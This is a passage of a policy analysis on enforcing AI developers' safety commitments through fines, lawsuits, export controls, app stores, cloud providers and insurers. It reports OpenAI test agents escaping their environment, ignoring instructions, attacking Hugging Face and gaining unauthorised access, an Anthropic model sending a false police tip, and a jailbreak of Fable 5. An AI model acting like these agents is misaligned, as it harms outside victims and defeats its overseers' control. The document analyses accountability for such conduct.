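Anthropic's revenue can illustrate what the deterrence condition means for a large developer. Gallagher cited reports in spring 2026 that it was approaching $20 billion a year. This example does not imply that Anthropic has broken any of these laws.

At that rate, the company takes in SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation every 26 minutes. A 3% fine would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

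Suppose a company of this size skips a promised test, releases its model a week early and earns 1% more revenue that week, a gain of about $3.8 million. If the court counts one violation, skipping the test is profitable under SB 53 even if the company is certain to be caught and fined the maximum. If the court counts four, the maximum fine slightly exceeds the gain, but it would deter the company only if punishment were almost certain.

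From 2028, all three American states will be able to penalise a failure to follow a framework. For a repeat offender, the maximum for one violation in each state comes to $7 million: $1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois. The table shows how likely exposure and punishment together must be for the largest fine to cancel the gain:

| Gain from the violation | California: $1 million | Three states: $7 million | EU: $600 million |
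|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 50% | 7% | 0.1% |
| $3.8 million | Impossible | 54% | 0.6% |
| $100 million | Impossible | Impossible | 17% |

The European figure is a maximum. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate and consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The Act also bases the maximum on the previous year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company is well below its current annual rate. But the European maximum rises as a company grows, while the American limits are fixed.

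Even small American fines can make it worthwhile for a company to publish a framework, because failing to publish saves very little. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all produced documents for the new laws. The fines are a weaker deterrent against breaking an expensive promise, which can save a company far more. A lawsuit also harms a company beyond the penalty, because the company may have to hand over internal documents and explain itself in public. That harm has no fixed limit, but it depends on an attorney general who is willing to spend years on a case that may bring the state $1 million.

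The EU can take a model off the market, which could cost the company more than a fine. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $1 billion. This power is the closest in any of these laws to a browser's power to distrust a certificate authority. Removing a model would also interrupt the work of every European business that relied on it, so the Commission may hesitate to remove a popular one.

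## Who acted after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next four months, attorneys general from 16 states, a federal agency and the European Commission pressed OpenAI for answers or changes, and California sued the company. The attack is the fullest test so far of who responds when a company's AI system does harm.

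### The victim noticed first

The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. According to the complaint the California Attorney General's Office filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, so outsiders did not need a safety framework or an evaluator's report to learn of it. A smaller victim might never have noticed the intrusion.

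More incidents came to light afterwards. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports an allegation that thousands of OpenAI agents ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May. OpenAI disclosed several other incidents in September, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' scorecard on the company.

### From disclosure to lawsuit

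| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the attack | 0 |
| August | Attorneys general of 15 states write to OpenAI | – |
| September 4 | Politico reports California's investigation | 45 |
| September 7 | The European Commission says it is investigating the German incident | 48 |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 71 |
| October 14 | The Federal Trade Commission demands documents; Euronews reports similar requests from the EU's AI Office | 85 |
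| November 12 | Four nonprofits sue five AI developers | 114 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 118 |

Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, protect employees who report unlawful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Texas and Florida among the signatories. California, New York and Illinois, whose transparency laws fit the incident most closely, did not sign. The coalition relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws instead.

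A letter cannot force a company to stop testing, but the demand to preserve records has more effect because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning.

The California Attorney General's Office announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena at the end of the month.

Two weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Curi's unnamed source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. OpenAI promised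 to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

California took 118 days to sue OpenAI, whereas Microsoft removed DigiNotar's root certificates one day after the false Google certificate came to light. Microsoft only had to change its own product, but California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had to gather evidence that might persuade a judge. He still moved quickly for a public enforcer, since the FDA took years to send its first notice about missing trial results.

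The kind of violation probably explains much of the difference. Elected officials have good reason to respond to an attack, because it has a victim and makes headlines. This is rarely true of a missing document, and no lawsuit has followed the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

### Europe and the company blog post

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident must be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident").

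Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Even if he is right about the attack, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI when the news broke, because its power to impose fines began 12 days later.

OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German incident. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the separate RubyGems incident but had received no formal report on it. This does not prove a breach, since the incident may have fallen below the reporting threshold. But because the threshold is unclear, each company initially decides for itself whether it has to report.

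In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, explains that the office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A false answer to such a request, unlike a misleading blog post, can bring a fine under the Act.

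Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape during testing. Most of the Act concerns products that companies put on the EU market, and no customer could buy these experimental versions. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that arise from development as well as from use. If the Act doesn't cover models in testing, the AI Office could restrict a model that Europeans use but might have no power over a more dangerous one that is still being tested.

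### What California alleges

Bonta filed the state's case in San Francisco Superior Court against the company, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The state mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures and endangering people through its testing.

According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, but deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with them. It assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

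The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI's agents also gained access to databases of widely used code and to foreign government databases that held health information. They say agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure too, and obtained administrator access to critical systems. According to the lawyers, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those incidents may not have been attacks on outsiders.

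OpenAI has said publicly that its agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, whether its assurances were misleading, or whether its testing was unlawful. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a plaintiff expects to support but has not yet proved.

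OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

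OpenAI is right that other developers have the same problem. The FTC and the AI Office also questioned Anthropic, and the nonprofits sued five developers. But misconduct by other developers would not excuse OpenAI's own. The argument is also weaker against the accusation of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own safeguards. It is more persuasive when applied to remedies. If a court forced only OpenAI to slow its testing, its competitors could gain from the delay even if their own tests were no safer.

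### The dispute over withheld information

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

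Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the correspondence. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and companies often argue for longer than that over what a subpoena covers. Redactions may also protect a victim or hide an unpatched security flaw. But neither reason would justify refusing to tell the state how many incidents there were and how serious each was.

The dispute also shows that an investigator can obtain more information than a company discloses voluntarily. Bonta's office obtained an admission of more than 80 losses of control, even though it considered the company's answers inadequate. In a lawsuit, the state can also ask a judge to order the release of documents and can question witnesses under oath.

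### Why use general law?

The state sued under two laws that don't mention AI. Its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law covers things that interfere with the rights or safety of a whole community, such as pollution or a blocked road.

SB 53 does not appear on the cover of the complaint, but the state could still use it in the case. The UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition, so a failure to follow a safety framework under SB 53 could support a UCL claim.

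In their introduction to the complaint, the state's lawyers do not explain why they chose general law. Three advantages seem likely to have mattered.

General law, such as nuisance law, fits the facts better than SB 53, which mainly concerns disclosure and a developer's own framework. SB 53's narrow duty to report incidents may not cover the attack. Under nuisance law, the state can argue that the testing itself was dangerous, regardless of what OpenAI had promised or reported.

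General law also offers more remedies. The state seeks an injunction, civil penalties and abatement, which means ending the nuisance. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but an order to change how it tests models could delay its next product.

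The penalties could be small or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, writes that the state wants monetary damages, but the cover of the complaint lists civil penalties, which punish a violator instead of compensating its victims. The UCL allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum for 400 violations equals one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total could reach only $200,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million customers who had seen a misleading statement.

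State lawyers have already used general law against OpenAI. In June 2026, before the attack, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's effects on users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims that include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General asks the court to hold Altman personally liable. According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot when California filed its case.

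The main disadvantage of general law is that it does not set out in advance what a developer has to do. A certificate authority can read in the Baseline Requirements how quickly it must revoke a faulty certificate. Nuisance law has no comparable rule for how secure a test environment must be, so a judge would have to work out a standard after the event, with experts on both sides disagreeing. OpenAI will presumably argue that testing software on its own computers is nothing like polluting a river. Bonta gave a simpler rule at his press conference, quoted by Barmann: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The case depends on what "proper" means, which AI developers are still working out themselves.

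### The nonprofits sue five developers

Four days before California filed its case, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies only on that law and asks for court orders, not money.

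The plaintiffs cite incidents involving more than one company. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and gained access to an Australian government health database. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and another incident involved paywalled vote-count data in Georgia. The nonprofits say news reports put the number of attacks and similar events under investigation in the dozens, then the hundreds, then the thousands.

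Much of their argument relies on the developers' own statements. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a warning in Anthropic's November filing for a stock market listing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but weaker evidence that any particular practice broke the law. A judge may also hesitate to grant a broad order based on harms that have not happened.

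Private groups can sue without waiting for an official to act, but they have less power than the state. They cannot collect the UCL's civil penalties and, unlike the Attorney General, they must show that they themselves lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. If the nonprofits can't show such a loss, the court may dismiss the case without deciding whether the developers' testing is safe enough.

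### What Bonta gained from the 2025 restructuring

Bonta already had unusual influence over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, and his office supervises charitable assets in California. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. An objection from California or Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, could have delayed the plan. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) describes an investigation of about a year and a half, followed by concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Delaware issued its own statement of no objection, described in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

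The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27. Several bear on the attack:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safety measures and even stop a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
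- Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and OpenAI must give the office "timely information about its operations".
- The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the agreement, which can end only if both sides consent in writing.

These terms could help the state. If OpenAI withheld details of its incidents, Bonta could argue that it also broke its promise to provide timely information. OpenAI would probably answer that the clause covers preparation for regular meetings, not an investigation. If the company hurried its tests for growth, as Bonta alleges, that would seem to conflict with the rule that directors consider only the mission. But the rule governs board decisions, and the directors may never have discussed the test environment.

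The agreement contains no penalties, so if OpenAI breaks it, the state has to ask a court for an order. Bonta relied on OpenAI's statements when he agreed not to object, and he expressly reserved all his rights, so he could try to reopen the matter if those statements were untrue. But undoing a restructuring after investors have put money into the new company would be very disruptive, and a judge might be as reluctant to do it as browser makers were to remove Symantec overnight. Bonta had the most leverage while OpenAI still needed his consent. American bank regulators have similar leverage when a bank with a poor lending record applies for a merger.

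Critics doubt that the agreement has changed much. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the attack, and that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline for adding another independent member. The report card also says that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the agreement sets no staffing requirement. It gives the committee powers and obliges the company to provide the Foundation with reasonable resources.

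When the restructuring went through, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", as the coalition Not For Private Gain noted at the time. He has now sued the Foundation as well as the company, but he cites neither the agreement nor charity law on the cover of his complaint.

### No fine or order by December

Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December, no court or regulator had publicly fined OpenAI over the attack or ordered it to change its testing.

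OpenAI has nevertheless changed some of its conduct. It has published reports, strengthened safeguards and written to California's governor to support amending SB 53 to require shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The company may have acted out of embarrassment, fear of the investigations or concern about its own models, and the timing is consistent with all three. The changes are voluntary, so OpenAI can reverse them unless a court or a new law makes them binding.

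Other developers can now expect a response if their agents attack a well-known company. This raises the chance of action in the deterrence condition, but the size of the sanction is still unknown because it depends on a judge who may take years to decide.

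## Who could do for AI what browsers do for certificates?

California's case against OpenAI may take years to decide, but a business partner can hurt an AI developer within hours by refusing to deal with it. Developers depend on cloud providers for computing power, on app stores and model-hosting sites for distribution, on businesses and governments for sales, and on insurers to cover some of their losses. Governments can also close a market to developers or forbid exports.

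A single major browser can ruin a certificate authority's (CA's) product by refusing to trust its certificates, and few of these gatekeepers have comparable power over AI developers. A developer can usually choose among cloud providers, so a refusal by one would force an expensive move, but only a refusal by all of them would stop the developer.

The table compares the candidates with browser makers on four features of the browser's lever that depend on who holds it.

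| Gatekeeper | Public rules, openly applied? | Reason to act? | Can the developer manage without it? | Can it respond in stages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers (for CAs) | Yes | Strong: bad certificates endanger their users | No | Yes: set a cut-off date |
| Cloud providers | Partly: public terms, private enforcement | Weak: developers are major customers, and some providers own shares in them | Usually, at a cost: competitors also rent computing power | Yes: refuse a new model |
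| App stores | Partly: public rules, private warnings | Moderate: harmful apps damage their reputation | Partly: websites still work | Yes: reject an update |
| Model-hosting sites | Partly: public terms | Moderate: a dangerous model damages their reputation | Yes: it can post the files elsewhere | Hardly: existing copies keep working |
| Large business customers | No: private contracts | Weak: other people usually suffer the harm | Yes, unless many leave | Yes: skip a new model |
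| Government buyers | Partly: public purchasing rules, wide discretion | Mixed: public safety, but also politics | Usually: other customers remain | Yes: end one contract |
| Insurers | No: private policies | Strong for losses they cover, none for those they exclude | Yes, if it can bear its own losses | Yes: raise the price or add conditions |
| States that control exports or market access | Varies: EU law is public, the US framework is secret | Strong, but open to political motives | Not in a large market | Yes: restrict one model or group of users |

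### Apple's private warning over Grok

In early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Many of the images appeared on Musk's social network, X. On January 9, three Democratic senators urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. Senator Ron Wyden's office cited researchers who found that the Grok app had created more than 70 sexualised images of children since August.

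Anyone could see this misconduct, and the stores already had written rules against it. AppleInsider noted that Apple's guidelines bar offensive or "just plain creepy" content. The senators also reminded both companies how quickly they had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents.

Apple never removed Grok. In April, NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told the senators what it had done privately. According to the main passage, quoted in MacTech (2026), Apple had reviewed new versions of X and Grok and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. Apple rejected the new version of Grok, warned xAI that it might remove the app, and accepted a later version after further changes. What Google did is less clear.

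Governments acted at about the same time. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia a day later, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. On January 14, X restricted Grok's image generation. The Herald (2026) reported that Malaysia restored access that month because of X's new safeguards, and that the Philippines planned to do the same after the developer promised to remove its image-manipulation tools.

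Regulators with the power to fine X moved more slowly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations in January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and can seek to block its service in the UK, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In late March, RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) still treated X's compliance as an open question.

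Apple's threat, the national blocks and the prospect of fines all put pressure on xAI in the same month, so it is hard to say which changed Grok. Apple also had a reason to stress its own role, since it was writing to senators who had called for tougher action. But its review probably helped. Users could easily bypass some of xAI's changes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026), and Apple rejected the first fix.

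Apple's secrecy made the threat less useful as a warning to others. Competing developers did not learn until April that Apple had been ready to remove a major chatbot, whereas every CA could read Google's complaints about Entrust on the day Google announced its decision. For Google, removing Grok could also have looked like an attack on a rival, because its own chatbot, Gemini, competes with Grok. CAs similarly complain that Google both judges them and competes with them.

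### Two models withdrawn in one evening

In June 2026 the US government showed how much faster a state can act when it controls a market directly. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable, and the government had not objected.

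Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe what happened next:

- On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, that could help with a cyberattack.
- On June 12, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.
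- Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States.
- By 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The government reopened Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

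The government cited national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw minor. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

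Amazon had found a weakness in a product, but no misconduct had been exposed. The government did not publicly accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or one of its own safety commitments, and Anthropic had said at launch that it did not expect any model's safeguards to be perfect. If Sacks is right, Anthropic can be criticised for refusing to fix the weakness, but officials demanded the fix on the same day that they issued the order.

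The legal basis was also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce most likely used its power to tell a company by letter that it needs an export licence, and that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein considered this legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use software that stays on American servers.

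Companies still cannot read the standard the government applies. President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release. In October, Conner (2026) of the left-leaning Center for American Progress wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The free-market R Street Institute was just as critical, arguing that the June 12 order amounted to the compulsory approval that the executive order had ruled out.

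The export controls changed what companies did. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to launch it widely, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

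But such a power does little to make companies keep their safety commitments. A sanction deters violations only if violators are more likely to suffer it than companies that comply. If a developer has a 10% chance of losing its newest model whether or not it keeps its promises, the threat gives it no reason to keep them, though it does give it a reason to please officials. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, no regulator publicly ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model.

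### Amazon as investor, host and informant

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It is also Anthropic's main supplier of computing power. Amazon's part in the June order shows that a large shareholder may still report a flaw in a developer's product, though Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. He had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

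Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw and then told officials, who decided what to do. Cutting off service to Anthropic would have been much more expensive for Amazon, because it would have endangered its investment and what the Miami Herald describes as a $100 billion computing commitment. Mozilla, by contrast, loses no income when it rejects a CA.

Amazon might also have achieved little by acting alone, because Google and Microsoft offer Fable 5 through their clouds too. Some developers, such as Google, do not need an outside provider because they run their models in their own data centres.

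Cloud providers could act earlier than any other private gatekeeper, because many developers need them long before a product reaches the public. Training and testing a large model require enormous computing power, so a provider could in principle stop a dangerous experiment. But it would first have to know about the experiment, and customers normally expect their cloud provider not to look at what they are running.

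### Buyers who want something else

Customers can punish a developer by leaving, but many of them want fewer safeguards. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, and says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Many users also complained that the safeguards blocked too much. A business loses time whenever its coding assistant refuses a harmless request.

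The US government has already used its buying power against Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that prevents military contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the label in court.

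Anthropic lost this business because it insisted on a restriction, which is almost the opposite of breaking a safety commitment. The loss was also bearable, since by June the company had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Herrera and Nolan. A government could use the same power to enforce safety commitments by writing them into its contracts, but this would work only if developers believed that officials would drop a supplier for breaking the commitments and not for displeasing the president.

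### What insurers will not cover

Insurers could discipline developers before anything goes wrong. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so it may inspect a company and, if the company is careless, charge it more or refuse to cover it. The insurer can act without proving misconduct, even on a weakness that breaks no rule.

But insurers only have a reason to prevent losses they cover, and many are trying to avoid covering losses from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of exclusions, which are clauses that rule out payment for a particular kind of loss. Insurers lack reliable data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. They also worry about correlated losses, since one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

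Developers have had trouble finding enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much as it might need for future lawsuits, according to EconoFact. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also says that its current insurance may not be sufficient for a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

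Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The filing also shows that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion settlement of an ordinary copyright dispute, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A catastrophe could cost many times that.

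A limit on cover also weakens the insurer's interest in safety. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and better testing would halve that chance. An insurer that covered the whole loss would expect to pay $50 million a year, so it could offer a discount of up to $25 million for the testing. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the expected payment is only $1 million, and the discount can be no more than $500,000. Testing that costs $5 million would pay for itself under the first policy but not the second.

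Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay for their own losses, which would leave no outside insurer that could refuse to cover them. Insurance would therefore put strong pressure on developers only if a law required them to buy it from an independent insurer, or if they could not attract customers or investors without it.

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb, as it did for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act. CSIS also proposes licensed organisations to verify developers' safety. This verification would be essential, because insurers have little reason to prevent a loss that taxpayers will pay for.

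### Where the comparison with certificates breaks down

Even a gatekeeper with a strong interest in safety would face problems that browser makers do not have.

Customers cannot replace a model as easily as a certificate. A business that has built its products on one model has to test the replacement and may have to rewrite its software. For some models, no replacement is as good. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. When the government blocked it, organisations that were using it to repair their own systems also lost access, though some of them were the first to get it back.

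A developer can also use a model without distributing it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so no app store, hosting site or customer could have refused them. A state can restrict a model's use even inside the company that developed it. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. Under the unpublished US framework, a developer would also have to limit its employees' access to a new model during the government's 30-day review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

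Browsers can reject a certificate that is already in use, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, because a copy on someone's own computer needs no permission to run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A hosting site can delete a model to slow its spread, but people who already have the files can keep using and sharing them. The US framework does not restrict open-weight models after their release either.

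Misconduct is also harder to define than misissuance. A bank knows whether it ordered a certificate, but Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the same jailbreak, which one called a weapon and the other called routine defensive work. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes to score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. But Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how quickly it should respond to a jailbreak, which leaves enforcement to the developer rather than to a gatekeeper, as browsers are for certificates.

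### Refusing only the next model

Some of these problems are smaller if a gatekeeper does not have to cut a developer off completely. It could keep accepting the developer's existing models and refuse the next one, much as browser makers use cut-off dates.

The US government's June order worked partly in this way. It blocked Anthropic's two newest models but left all the others available, so customers could still use those. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, but only for "certain trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press. Apple also took a middle course with Grok, rejecting an update rather than ignoring the app's violations or removing it.

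Losing the right to sell new models would hurt a developer quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a developer that could sell only its July model would soon fall behind. Its customers would have time to move. A cloud provider that refused only the new models would also lose less money, because it could keep earning from the older ones.

This approach would probably work best when a developer has failed to publish a document. If a developer launched a model without the safety report it had promised, a cloud provider could keep the model out of its catalogue until the report appeared. Nobody would have to judge how dangerous the model was, and the developer could end the sanction by publishing the report. App stores are less suited to this because a developer can often change the model on its own servers without submitting a new version of the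 app.

Blocking the next model does not help when the dangerous model is already in use, or when the developer runs it only internally. A developer refused by one cloud provider could still go to another. Providers could prevent that by agreeing to refuse the same model, but competitors who jointly boycott a customer may break antitrust law. A statute could make such an agreement unnecessary by forbidding every provider to host a new model until its developer had published the required report.

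## How can sanctions be made usable without driving violations out of sight?

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic announced all this itself, and by mid-October the Federal Trade Commission and the EU's AI Office were demanding documents from it. Other developers could conclude that it is safer not to search their old logs, or not to disclose what they find.

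A company can reduce its penalties by breaking fewer rules or by letting fewer people find out when it breaks them. It can hide violations without lying by leaving old logs unread, keeping awkward findings out of email, or no longer running the tests that produce those findings. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky described a similar pressure when he explained why the company dropped its promise to pause.

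According to Shen and colleagues, ignoring AB 2013, California's law on training data, can be cheaper than complying with it, because a developer that describes its data honestly may give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit.

Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a rule, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out if it says nothing. Reporting pays if

penalty after a report < (chance of discovery) × (total penalty after concealment).

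| Penalty if the developer reports | Total penalty if it conceals and outsiders find out | Expected cost of concealing | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2 million | $0.4 million | No |
| $1 million | $6 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
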